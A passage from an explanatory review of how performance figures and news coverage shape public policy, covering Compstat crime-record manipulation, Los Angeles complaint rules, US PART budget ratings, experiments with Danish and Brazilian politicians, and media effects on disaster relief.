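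Eckhouse tested this with records from 47 cities between 1990 and 2013, comparing each city before and after it adopted Compstat and allowing for national trends. Outside New York, adoption came with about 3,500 more arrests a year for minor offences such as drug possession and disorderly conduct, about 12% of the number in a typical city. The margin of error is wide, from almost no increase to about 7,000 more arrests. Including New York raises the estimate to more than 20,000. She found no fall in serious crime.

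Eckhouse looked for manipulation in how often American police declare reported crimes "unfounded", meaning that they have concluded the crime didn't happen. Police can justify this more easily for rape than for other crimes because of false beliefs about how often people invent rape allegations. After cities adopted Compstat, the share of reported rapes that police called unfounded rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 6.8%, an increase of 28%.

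Better record-keeping could also have uncovered more false reports. But it should then have raised the unfounded share for other crimes too, and Eckhouse found no clear change for murder or car theft. Car theft is a good comparison because some owners report false thefts to claim insurance.

Her results could still be wrong if cities adopted Compstat just as something else changed, such as a new mayor demanding tougher policing. Economists have since shown that comparing places that adopt a policy at different times can also mislead if the policy's effects grow over the years. More minor arrests are easier to defend than manipulated rape records, since some residents want police to deal with drunkenness and vandalism.

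Downgrading a crime can put people in danger. Eckhouse describes how police in one New York neighbourhood recorded a series of sexual assaults in 2002 as trespassing and other minor offences. Nobody noticed the pattern for two months, while the attacker became bolder. A detective found the misfiled reports only after the man was caught and confessed.

Police forces that want to record more crimes as solved can also accuse the wrong people. Adamson and Rentschler (2021), in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*, quote a Florida officer's account of orders to arrest Black people with criminal records and blame them for unsolved burglaries. The aim was a 100% clearance rate. Donald Campbell had written about similar abuses of clearance rates in the 1970s.

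### Counting complaints in Los Angeles

Counting misconduct can distort policing as much as counting crimes. In the late 1990s a scandal over theft and violence by an anti-gang squad led the Los Angeles Police Department to tighten discipline. From 1998 the department investigated every complaint from the public. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, and the number of officers removed for misconduct rose from an average of 13 a year to 55.

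Prendergast (2021) found in *Drive and Wave* that arrests per recorded crime fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002. Officers used the title phrase to mean driving past trouble without stopping. Late in 2002 the department let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, mainly because investigators couldn't keep up with the caseload. Arrests per crime were back at their old level by 2006.

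The reversal makes this evidence unusually convincing. The department didn't publicize the 2002 change, so the public had little reason to behave differently. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices nearby areas and did not change its rules, showed no similar swing, even in places surrounded by the city force's territory. Drug arrests, which depend heavily on officers choosing to act, fell by 44% and then recovered. In a 1999 survey, nearly nine in ten officers said fear of discipline kept them from doing their jobs proactively.

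An officer who stops a suspect risks a complaint, while one who drives past rarely does, because the victim may never learn that an officer could have helped. Prendergast therefore recommends giving victims as well as suspects more say in oversight. Without that change, counting complaints more strictly makes avoiding people the safest way for officers to keep a clean record.

Fewer arrests did not necessarily make residents worse off overall, because some of the arrests that police stopped making may have involved illegal force. After 2002 the police used force 35% more often relative to crime. But homicides in the city force's area rose by 49% while complaints counted most, and fell by 30% in the three years after the rules loosened. Homicides there were already following a different trend from those in the sheriff's area before 1998, so the link with homicide is less certain than the link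 with arrests.

### Washington's crime records

A more recent dispute in Washington, DC, was about whether police had made crime look less serious. In May 2025 the city's police department put a district commander on leave over accusations that he had altered crime figures. In August President Trump took temporary control of the department and said the city's figures were fake.

The office of Jeanine Pirro, the federal prosecutor for the city, reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. In December 2025 she said that police had misclassified a significant number of crimes, which made crime look lower than it was, but that the evidence didn't justify criminal charges. The same month, in an interim report based on interviews with eight commanders, a Republican-led House committee accused the police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressing them to classify crimes as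 less serious offences and of punishing those who reported bad numbers. Smith, who had already announced that she was leaving, denied manipulating the figures.

Trump appointed Pirro, and the committee's majority belonged to his party, so both had a political interest in discrediting the city's figures. Other records suggest that crime did fall, though by less than the department reported. The department's public count of violent crime fell by 35% in 2024, while the broader count in the FBI's national statistics fell by about 10%. The public count leaves out some serious assaults, so an officer could remove an attack from it by choosing a slightly lesser charge. Homicides, which are much harder to reclassify, fell by 32%, from 274 to 187.

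### Sanctions, audits and the cheapest way to improve a figure

The comparison with Scotland suggests that targets have more effect when managers face consequences. Publishing results may be enough to have some effect on its own. In 2001 Wales stopped publishing tables of schools' exam results, while England continued. Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth found that Welsh pupils then fell behind similar English pupils by a total of about two exam grades per pupil across all subjects. The best quarter of schools showed no clear decline. English schools may have gained partly by concentrating on the exams in the tables, so the difference in learning could be smaller.

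Attaching consequences to a target also makes cheating more tempting, as Chicago's teachers showed. Whether a target does more good than harm depends largely on the easiest way for staff to improve the figure. In an emergency department, that was often to see the patient sooner, which is what patients needed. Police have no equally direct way to reduce robberies, and officers write the reports that determine whether a robbery is counted as one. On the evidence here, England's hospital targets probably helped patients on balance, and No Child Left Behind helped with mathematics. Compstat did harm without measurably reducing serious crime.

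Audits can discourage false records. In 2014 inspectors estimated that police in England and Wales were recording about 81% of the crimes reported to them. Inspectors then regularly checked samples of calls against crime records, and by 2022 forces were recording about 92%. Chicago's retest shows that a small sample can be enough if staff cannot predict or control it. For the same reason, Bevan and Hood recommended making English health targets less predictable.

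An audit of records would not have protected the eye patients in Bristol, however, because the hospital could have reported its first appointments accurately while other patients went blind. Preventing such harm requires measuring what happens to the people a target leaves out, or giving staff enough freedom to miss the target when a patient's health depends on it.

Better audits also hurt the government politically. As with the British robbery figures, better recording makes crime appear to rise, and opposition politicians can quote the increase. A minister who cares mainly about the next set of figures has little reason to pay for inspectors who will make those figures look worse.

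## Whether performance figures change politicians' decisions

Hospital managers and police commanders try to improve their performance figures because their superiors judge them by those figures. The politicians who receive the figures have more freedom in how they respond. If a programme scores badly, they can cut its budget, increase it to help the programme improve, dispute the score or ignore it. To find out whether figures influence politicians, researchers have studied budget records, run experiments in which politicians read invented data, and examined what governments adopted after policy trials.

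### Grades for American programmes

In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration introduced the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), a questionnaire that gave each federal programme a score from 0 to 100. Examiners at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, settled the answers with the agency that ran the programme. Half of the score depended on the programme's results, and the rest on its purpose, planning and management. The OMB wanted the scores to inform funding but never promised to set budgets by formula. Such a formula would have been hard to defend because, as Gilmour and Lewis (2006) point out in *Does Performance Budgeting Work?*, few people would slash the Border Patrol's budget for failing to seal the Mexican border.

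One study compared the performance scores of the first 234 programmes with the budget Bush proposed for 2004, leaving out programmes whose budgets changed by more than half. The average change was an increase of 3.6%. Programmes that scored 33.6 points higher, roughly the difference between a weak programme and a strong one, had proposed budget changes that were 2.7 to 4.0 percentage points higher on average. This implies an increase of about 2% for a weak programme and about 5% for a strong one. The score and the department's political leaning together explained only 4% of the variation in budget changes.

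Politics may also have affected the scores. Programmes founded under Democratic presidents scored about 5.5 points lower than those founded under Republicans, perhaps because examiners were biased or the programmes' aims were harder to achieve. Gilmour and Lewis tried to remove this influence with instrumental variables, such as whether a political appointee ran the programme. The estimated effect of scores on budgets then disappeared. But the new estimate had a margin of error of more than three percentage points per ten points of score, so an effect as large as the original one is still possible.

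Higher scores were associated with more money only in departments with a Democratic agenda and in those that Republicans had wanted to close. The administration may have scored every programme but used the scores mainly when funding those it liked least.

For the next year's budget, Gilmour and Lewis (2005), in *Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB*, found that a score ten points higher went with a budget change four to five percentage points higher, compared with about one point the year before. The split between departments had disappeared. They also looked at programmes whose scores had changed, and found that a ten-point rise again went with a budget change four to five points higher. A programme's politics would rarely change within a year, so the score was the likelier cause. However, the OMB mostly reassessed programmes whose managers asked for it, and managers of well-connected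 programmes may have been quicker to ask.

The parts of the score had very different effects on the proposed 2005 budget. The table shows the estimated change in the budget, in percentage points, for ten more points on each part.

| Part of the score | Weight in the total | Programmes first graded for 2004 | Programmes first graded for 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | 20% | +3.3 | +5.8 |
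| Strategic planning | 10% | +0.1 | +1.9 |
| Management | 20% | +1.9 | −0.7 |
| Results | 50% | +2.4 | −0.3 |

Purpose mattered more than results in both groups, and results had no detectable effect in the newer one. If the OMB had simply followed the total, ten points on results would have mattered two and a half times as much as ten points on purpose. The questions on purpose included whether the programme met an existing need, and the answer to that depends a good deal on the politics of the person answering. The OMB relied on these questions partly because many programmes had no adequate measure of results. It rated 41% of the newly graded programmes "results not demonstrated".

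The scores still left much to the president's discretion. Bush proposed a 16% increase for veterans' compensation, which the government owes by law, and no money for a scheme that helped states pay for jailing illegal immigrants, although both had the same very low score of 15. Among the programmes first graded for 2004, scores had a large effect on budgets below $75 million and almost none on those above $500 million, perhaps because large programmes usually have beneficiaries who will defend them. Among programmes graded later, however, the effect did not clearly differ by size.

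### What Congress did with the grades

A president proposes a budget, but Congress decides it. *How Credible Is the Evidence, and Does It Matter?* (Heinrich, 2011) followed 95 health and social programmes from the year before their assessment to 2008. Programmes with better evidence got higher scores, but neither the evidence nor the scores had a discernible effect on later funding. Funding rose most in agencies that got a lot of attention from Congress.

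Heinrich's result is weaker evidence against the ratings than it looks, because she measured funding changes in dollars, so a few enormous health programmes could hide an effect of several per cent on small ones. She also cites a study by Blanchard that covered more programmes and found a link between results scores and what Congress approved. But Stalebrink and Frisco reviewed nearly 7,000 reports of congressional hearings and concluded that members rarely used the ratings in funding decisions. According to Joyce (2011), many in Congress suspected the administration of rigging the scores against programmes it opposed.

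By the end of Bush's presidency, the OMB had graded 1,017 programmes. The share rated effective or moderately effective had risen from 30% to 51%, and the share rated "results not demonstrated" had fallen from 50% to 17%. Programmes may have improved, or their staff may have learned how to answer the questions. In a government survey cited in Nextgov's *White House to change program assessments* (2009), only 26% of managers who knew the grading system said their agencies used its results in decisions, and only 14% said it improved performance.

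Barack Obama's administration stopped the grading in 2009 and asked agencies to choose a few priority goals. Nextgov's *Creators of PART predict a lasting legacy* (2007) had reported a former OMB official's prediction that the ratings would end as the previous administration's reforms had. Target programmes in Britain and New Zealand have ended in the same way. The budget officials stayed, however. About a fifth of the savings in Obama's first list of programmes to end came from programmes that Bush had also wanted to end, and Joyce thinks the same examiners probably drew up both lists. Congress accepted $6.8 billion of the $17 billion in cuts.

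### Danish councillors and unwelcome figures

In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) tested how politicians interpret performance figures, something budget records can't show. They invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. The councillors first said how far they thought private companies should provide public services, a question that divides Danish parties. They then saw invented figures on two suppliers and judged which performed better.

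The figures took some effort to interpret but had only one right answer. For example, if supplier A has 120 satisfied users and 30 dissatisfied ones, and supplier B has 180 and 60, B has more satisfied users but A satisfies a larger share of its users (80% against 75%). Some councillors saw the suppliers labelled "A" and "B", and others saw them labelled "public" and "private". Errors that follow a councillor's ideology once the suppliers are labelled "public" and "private" can't be due to poor arithmetic alone.

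Councillors tended to misread figures that contradicted their views. The researchers had expected more evidence to reduce this bias, because people should eventually find it too uncomfortable to deny the obvious. In a third experiment, they varied how much information councillors received without changing which supplier performed better. Councillors' prior views affected their answers more when they had more information. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens behaved similarly, so politicians' experience with official data seems to offer little protection against the bias. *Biased by Design?*, which summarizes later research, reports that politicians resisted attempts to reduce the bias more than the public did.

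A politician can also read every figure correctly and still reach the conclusion they wanted. Suppose a private school has better test scores and a public school has happier pupils. A councillor who favours public schools can decide that happiness matters more, but would have put test scores first if the results had been reversed. Christensen, Dahlmann and colleagues found this switching in an experiment with 988 Danish councillors (*Why Decision-Makers May Learn More From a Less Comprehensive Performance Measurement System*). Correcting misreadings of the figures wouldn't prevent it.

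A politician who chooses the goal after seeing the results is not optimizing any indicator. Publishing more indicators makes this easier, so Christensen and colleagues suggest leaving out those that are not central to an organization's work. But agencies could then more easily neglect the work that is no longer measured, as the Bristol eye hospital neglected follow-up appointments.

Figures can also change whom politicians blame. In *Biases and Governing*, Moynihan and Nielsen (2015) used an experiment on elected officials to argue that access to performance data creates its own biases. Poor school results made politicians hold head teachers more responsible for their schools' performance, but good results had no similar effect. This resembles how English voters reacted to council ratings, and it gives head teachers a similar incentive to avoid bad results rather than aim for excellent ones.

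### Brazilian mayors and a reminder letter

Mayors in Brazil responded to evidence much more readily. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard the findings. They valued studies with larger samples more highly but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries, although a result from a poor country might seem more relevant to many Brazilian towns.

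In the other experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen mayors to a session at a national convention. Those who came heard about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and received a printed summary. The researchers measured use of the letters 15 to 24 months after the session and found that informing mayors raised the probability that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points. Columbia Business School, where Hjort worked, describes this as a 33% increase, which implies a rise from about 30% to about 40%.

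Mayors had little reason to reject the letters, which are cheap, bring in money, and face no long-standing objection from any party. The session also gave mayors a specific thing to do, whereas a politician who receives a poor performance rating has to work out the remedy. The result shows that some mayors had not been using a good policy because they didn't know about it, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to findings against a policy they had campaigned for.

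### Helping officials compare programmes

Some officials want to follow the evidence but struggle to turn it into a decision. *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, from the Office of Evaluation Sciences, describes how Toma and Bell studied this in a 2021 survey of 192 American federal employees from 22 agencies. The employees read descriptions of programmes with different impacts and said how much each was worth.

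Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, report the results as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the value people assign to a programme for each 1% change in its impact. With an elasticity of 1, people would value a programme twice as much if it had twice the impact. The employees' elasticity was 0.33, so doubling the impact raised the value they assigned by only about 26%. For members of the public, the elasticity was 0.21, so doubling the impact raised the value by about 16%.

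The researchers then tested two aids. One showed programmes side by side, and the other combined several features of a programme's impact into a single number. The aids raised the employees' elasticity by 0.20, so that doubling the impact now raised a programme's value by about 44%. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* notes that people were also more certain of their answers afterwards. A low elasticity could be reasonable if officials distrust the reported impact or think the first benefits matter most. But the aids changed people's answers mainly by rearranging information they already had, which suggests that many had simply found the comparison difficult.

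Making officials more sensitive to a combined number is useful only if the number is a good one. The aid could lead officials who once gave a programme's impact too little weight to give too much weight to whatever the formula includes. The participants were also civil servants, and politicians, who need voters' support, might use the aid differently.

### What American cities did after their own trials

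American cities that pay for trials ought to be especially willing to use the results. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 73 randomized trials in 30 of these cities. Each tested a "nudge", such as a clearer letter or a text message, meant to get residents to do something like pay a bill. The researchers asked the 67 city departments that had run the trials between 2015 and 2019 whether they had adopted the version tested.

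Cities had adopted the nudge in 27% of trials, or about 20 trials. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Collins (2024) notes in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 25% of the nudges that appeared to make things worse. With so few trials, chance could hide a moderate preference for nudges that worked, and some of the negative results were probably noise. Even so, a city that chose on the evidence should have rejected nearly all the nudges with negative results.

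The best predictor of whether a city adopted a nudge was whether it had been sending the message before the trial. Cities adopted about two thirds of the nudges that changed an existing letter or email and only about one in eight of those that needed a new one. A department that sends a water bill every month can easily keep the improved wording, but somebody has to remember to send a new postcard, and the person who ran the trial may have left. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so cost is not the main explanation. Researchers and practitioners had expected the evidence to matter more than it did.

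In Brazil, the obstacle was that many mayors had not heard of the research, which a short session could fix. The American departments had run the research themselves, but knowing the result was not enough to get it adopted. A figure may therefore have the most influence on decisions a government already makes routinely, such as next year's budget or the text of a tax letter.

### When officials cannot judge their police

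Sometimes politicians don't have the figures they need. In *Policing's Information Problem*, Friedman and Janszky argue that American officials lack the information to tell whether their police do a good job of keeping people safe, and so leave the police to run themselves. Officials get crime counts, but a fall in burglary doesn't show whether the police caused it or how many innocent people they stopped.

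Police departments have little reason to collect data on policing unless someone makes them. Harmon (2013) adds in *Why Do We (Still) Lack Data on Policing?* that the federal agencies responsible for gathering it have focused on serving law enforcement. Lawsuits could fill part of the gap, since each one describes an alleged failure and puts a price on it. But according to *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence*, officials rarely have much useful information about lawsuits over police misconduct. Some departments deliberately ignore the lawsuits, and in others employees have sabotaged data collection.

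Politicians with more staff and time seem better able to get data from agencies. In *The Politics of Police Data*, Cook and Fortunato found that police were more open with their data in states whose legislatures had more resources for overseeing them. Other differences between states may explain this, but the finding makes sense because an agency is more likely to answer a question if someone will notice when it doesn't.

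Friedman and Janszky want governments to weigh the costs and benefits of police practices and to review serious mistakes systematically. But they also describe officials who fear the police lobby, so better information might not be enough. For example, a mayor who doesn't want a fight with the police union may prefer not to know how many searches find nothing.

### Survey answers and real decisions

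Politicians appeared much less responsive to evidence in the Danish experiments than in the Brazilian one, perhaps partly because of the setting. The Danish councillors' answers had no practical consequences. A councillor who dislikes outsourcing might have picked the public supplier to make a point, without believing that it had performed better. In a real decision, an official would usually have worked out the percentages beforehand, and opponents on the council would quickly point out a mistake. But real decisions also involve lobbyists, party discipline and the next election, which could make politicians more biased than they were when answering a survey alone.

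The topics also differed. The Danish researchers chose outsourcing because councillors had strong feelings about it, while hardly anyone has strong feelings about reminder letters. No one has tried both topics in both settings, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results is due to the survey and how much to ideology. Dahlmann and Petersen, two of the Danish researchers, think that evidence eventually changes politicians' attitudes, because few can stay credible while denying something obvious for years. A survey that takes a few minutes would not detect such a gradual change.

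The American ratings involved real money, but unlike in the experiments, the people who graded programmes, the OMB's examiners, also helped to prepare their budgets. An examiner who thought well of a programme could give it a high score and recommend more money, so scores and budgets would move together even if the scores had no influence. The large effect of the "purpose" questions, which left the most room for opinion, fits this explanation well.

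The Brazilian experiment is the best evidence about a government's real choices, because the invitation went to randomly chosen mayors and the researchers checked what their municipalities later did. It shows that figures affected a decision, but not that politicians would sacrifice anything for a figure, since a mayor gives up very little by sending a reminder letter.

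## How news coverage and public attention steer policy

Politicians learn about public problems from both the news and official figures. News coverage and the figures usually rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell which one a minister is reacting to. Foreign disasters make this easier, because the other stories competing with an earthquake for news time are unrelated to how many people it hurt.

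### Disaster relief and the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the day a pupil shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the United States sent no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. Two days later the American ambassador declared that storm a disaster, which released aid.

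In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether such cases were a coincidence. They studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, and recorded whether the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first American agency to respond, gave any relief. The agency gave relief for 19% of the disasters, and the networks' evening news covered about 10%.

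Severe disasters get more coverage and more relief, so simply comparing disasters that did and didn't make the news would exaggerate the effect of coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used two instrumental variables, which should affect relief only by pushing a disaster off the news. One was whether the Olympic Games took place just after it struck. The other was how many minutes the evening news gave to its top three stories over the 40 days after the disaster. When a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, for example, the top three stories took up 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme.

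When the top three stories took 2.4 minutes longer, a disaster was about 4 percentage points less likely to make the news and 3 points less likely to get relief. Dividing 3 by 4 suggests that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 75 points. During the Olympics, a disaster was 5 points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to get relief, and the same calculation gives an impossible effect of more than 100 points. Using both story length and the Olympics as instruments, and holding deaths and the number of people affected constant, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 points to more than 100, so the effect is probably large but its size is very uncertain.

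This estimate applies only to disasters that the networks cover on a slow day and skip on a busy one. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 was certain to get relief regardless of coverage, and many small landslides never would. Across all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points on average. Ten times as many deaths raised it by about 10 points. On these estimates, a disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one at another time.

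Officials might also have been too busy with the big stories to think about a distant flood. This explanation is plausible for a war but less so for a sporting event. The Olympic result was just as strong without the Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which caused political disputes. Eisensee and Strömberg also dropped the third of each year's disasters that had the most competing news. The estimates stayed similar but became much less precise with fewer cases.

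The design shows that coverage affects relief but not how. Viewers may press their representatives to help, or politicians may want credit for helping in a disaster that voters have heard about. Officials may take coverage as a sign that the public already cares, or the coverage may make the public care. An official who uses the news to judge the public's priorities could use a good opinion poll instead, but one who wants credit would still favor disasters that get coverage.

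Relief decisions are also unusual. For most of the period, an ambassador who declared a disaster could release at most $25,000 at first, although larger sums often followed. Americans also know much less about storms in India than about their local hospital, so news may influence domestic policy less than it influences relief.

### Which disasters make the news

If relief follows coverage, victims of disasters that television doesn't cover are at a disadvantage. The table shows how often each type of disaster made the American evening news and how often it got relief. The last column estimates how many people each type of disaster would have to kill to match the coverage of an otherwise similar volcanic eruption that killed one person.

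| Type of disaster | On the news | Received US relief | Deaths for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruption | 30% | 27% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 21% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 17% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 22% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 12% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 30% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 13% | 38,920 |

In their introduction, Eisensee and Strömberg write that 40,000 people must die in a drought to get the same coverage as one death from a volcano. Their detailed results give that ratio for food shortages, and a much lower one for droughts. An eruption was 64 percentage points more likely to make the news than a food shortage with the same number of deaths. Ten times as many deaths added only about 14 points, so a food shortage would need about 4.6 tenfold increases in deaths to be as likely to make the news, and 10^4.6 is roughly 40,000. The ratio is very sensitive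 to the 64-point estimate, and would fall to about 3,900 if the true gap were 50 points. The data also include only 38 food shortages, so the ratio is best read as very large rather than as a precise figure.

Television networks rarely covered droughts, but droughts got relief slightly more often than volcanic eruptions did. The average drought killed and affected far more people than the average eruption, and officials evidently respond to need on that scale even without television coverage.

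More recent coverage in other countries is similarly uneven. *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) analysed 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage of the affected country rose by 7.4% in the three days after an earthquake, 2.1% after a wildfire and 1.3% after a storm. The study found no reliable increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

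Coverage also depended on where people died. Fetzer and Garg's model predicts that German media would give a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh about as much extra coverage as one that killed 43 in Italy. Indian media would give a storm that killed 45 people in Bangladesh as much as one that killed 100 in Italy. The study shows that the bias in coverage persists, but it did not measure aid, so it doesn't show whether governments still act on that bias.

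### Flood severity and American aid

Within the United States, officials follow a more formal procedure. After a flood, staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) list the counties that may need help before the president decides whether to approve aid. Farkas and Kim (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, compared these lists with flood severity estimates from a river-flow model, which neither politicians nor local officials could influence. A one-standard-deviation increase in severity made a county 14.5 percentage points more likely to be on the list, compared with an average chance of 22%.

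Politics had a smaller effect. In an average flood, a county was about 4 points less likely to be on the list if its vote margin for the sitting president was one standard deviation lower. This bias disappeared in the worst floods and seemed smaller when a career civil servant ran FEMA's regional office. Farkas and Kim did not test the effect of news, but their results resemble those for foreign relief in that other influences matter in doubtful cases, while a severe enough disaster gets help regardless. The study covers only floods for which the president eventually approved aid, so it may miss bias in earlier or later decisions.

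### Relief after a disaster and preparation before it

A government trying to minimize disaster losses would spend a good deal on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. American voters have given presidents little reason to do so. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied county results in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party won more votes where the federal government had spent more on disaster relief, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect.

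They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. These are averages, and further spending might have prevented less. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent nearly 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness, and the gap was growing:

| Three years before the election of | Relief per person | Preparedness per person | Relief per dollar of damage |
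|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $0.11 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $0.16 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $0.59 |

The preparedness figures leave out grants to fire departments, most of which were for dealing with terrorism. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that relief spending had grown partly because critics of the government's response to disasters such as Hurricane Andrew in 1992 focused on its failure to help victims afterwards.

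News coverage is one plausible reason for the voters' behaviour, since rescues attract more television coverage than floods that a levee prevented. Voters may also favour relief because it consists mostly of payments to particular people, while preparedness benefits everyone a little, and often only after the president who funded it has left office.

Voters do want preparedness. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked 2,932 Americans whether they would put disaster prevention or relief first, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical governors more for spending on prevention. However, the survey told them what the governor had done, and real voters seldom hear about a drainage project. Gilens and colleagues suggest that this may explain why prevention wins no votes. Politicians may also misjudge the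 public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think that voters care more about help after a disaster.

Both findings fit Mani and Mukand's model, in which governments neglect work that reveals little about their competence, even when voters value it highly. If the model is right, prominently publishing an annual estimate of the damage prevented by flood defences might change how presidents spend. That damage would be hard to estimate, though, because nobody can observe the flooding that would have happened without the defences.

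### Acting while the news is elsewhere

Politicians also take advantage of gaps in coverage. *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2021) studied four decades of executive orders, which let American presidents act without a vote in Congress. Presidents were more likely to sign them just before days when other big stories dominated the news. The pattern appeared only when the other party controlled at least part of Congress and was therefore likely to object. Coincidental timing should not depend on who controls Congress, so presidents probably chose some of these dates deliberately.

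Members of Congress also vote differently when the news covers politics less. *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress* (Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan, 2018) examines House votes on 1,525 bills around the dates of 200 American disasters. Immediately after a disaster, the evening news spent less time on politics, and members became more likely to vote the way their biggest interest-group donors wanted. This was true even of members whose constituents the disaster had not affected. The study cannot show whether members were repaying donors or voting as they had privately wanted to all along.

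A hurricane in Florida does not change the unemployment rate in Ohio or the merits of a bill on car loans, so a politician who cared only about results would vote the same way on the bill before and after the hurricane.

### Policies that stay still and then lurch

A broader theory of how attention affects policy, by the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, starts from the fact that a government faces far more problems than its leaders can think about at once. Most of the time, a small circle of officials, experts and interest groups runs each policy, and the policy barely changes even if the problem grows. Then a scandal, a disaster or a new argument draws in outsiders. News coverage attracts politicians, whose involvement attracts more coverage, and the policy changes abruptly.

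Suppose burglary rises by 3% a year. A government that followed the burglary count closely would raise the police budget by about 3% each year. In Jones and Baumgartner's account, a government is more likely to leave the budget alone for five years and then raise it by 16% after a notorious murder during a break-in. Both governments end up with the same budget, and the burglary count explains the total increase in both cases. But the murder explains the timing of the second government's increase, and public anger could easily have produced a 30% rise instead.

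In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner examined yearly changes in categories of American federal spending since the 1940s. They found more tiny changes and more enormous ones than in a normal bell curve, and fewer in between. They argue that if leaders weighed all the evidence, across dozens of unrelated indicators, good and bad news would partly cancel out each year and policy changes would roughly follow a bell curve. The actual pattern suggests that leaders concentrate on a few indicators at a time and ignore the rest.

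Uneven changes in spending can also have causes other than news coverage. Wars and recessions are abrupt, and legislatures and courts can block a change until the pressure for it becomes overwhelming, even if ministers have watched every figure carefully. So although the spending data are evidence that governments don't adjust smoothly to their indicators, they don't show how much of the unevenness comes from the news.

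### Prisons, crime and public mood

Between March 1992 and August 1994, the share of Americans who told Gallup that crime was the country's most important problem rose from 5% to 52%, while the recorded rate of violent crime fell slightly. Dennis Lowry and colleagues (2003) found that television news accounted for almost four times as much of the variation in this concern as crime rates did. In the summer of 1994, Congress passed a major crime act that paid for more police and prisons and lengthened some sentences.

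Peter Enns (2014) combined many survey questions into a single measure of how tough on crime Americans wanted the government to be. Changes in the imprisonment rate since 1953 followed this measure, even after he accounted for crime, drug use, inequality and the party in power. He estimated that there would have been about 20% fewer imprisonments if the public had stopped becoming more punitive in the mid-1970s.

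One country's history can't establish whether public concern led to a policy or the policy's supporters created the concern. Katherine Beckett argued in *Making Crime Pay* (1997) that politicians' campaigns against crime and drugs created much of the public concern they then claimed to be responding to. If she is right, that concern was not a fully independent reason for the policy.

In Britain, the crime figures seem to have had more influence on opinion. Will Jennings and colleagues (2017) found that the public became more punitive when crime rose and less so when it fell, and that imprisonment in turn followed the public's mood. Any such adjustment must have been slow when crime fell, because the prison population of England and Wales roughly doubled between 1993 and 2012, although crime was falling for most of that time. Long sentences partly explain this, since a law that Parliament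 passes when crime is high can keep people in prison for decades.

### Which problems parties and governments take up

Whether political attention follows an indicator depends on the issue. In *Agenda-Setting Dynamics in Canada* (2002), Stuart Soroka compared the attention that Canadian newspapers, the public and politicians gave to several issues. Attention to inflation and unemployment, which people experience directly, mostly followed actual conditions. Newspapers had more influence on attention to the environment, where few people can see the trend for themselves.

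Parties also choose which bad news to use. Christoffer Green-Pedersen and Rune Stubager (2010) followed Danish opposition parties over twenty years and found that they took up issues in the news mainly when they already had an interest in politicizing them. A rise in hospital waiting times is therefore more likely to become a political problem if a party expects to gain from debating hospitals.

The poll questions a government commissions reveal something about its priorities. Schnatterer and Durovic (2025), in *Government polling in times of crises*, examined those commissioned by the German federal government between 2013 and 2021. The government chose topics partly according to whether it had the money and legal power to act on them. But when the public considered an issue important, polling shifted towards problems on which the government had less room to act. A government with few options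 may want such a poll mainly to decide what to say. Since a poll costs little compared with a policy, this is better evidence that governments monitor public attention than that they act on it.

### New policies without new money

A government can respond to pressure by passing a law and then fail to pay for carrying it out. Fernández-i-Marín, Hinterleitner and colleagues call this "empty responsiveness" in *Do Governments Put Their Money Where Their Mouth Is?*. They studied social policy in 15 European countries from 1990 to 2020, comparing the number of new measures on unemployment, pensions and children with growth in the social budget the following year.

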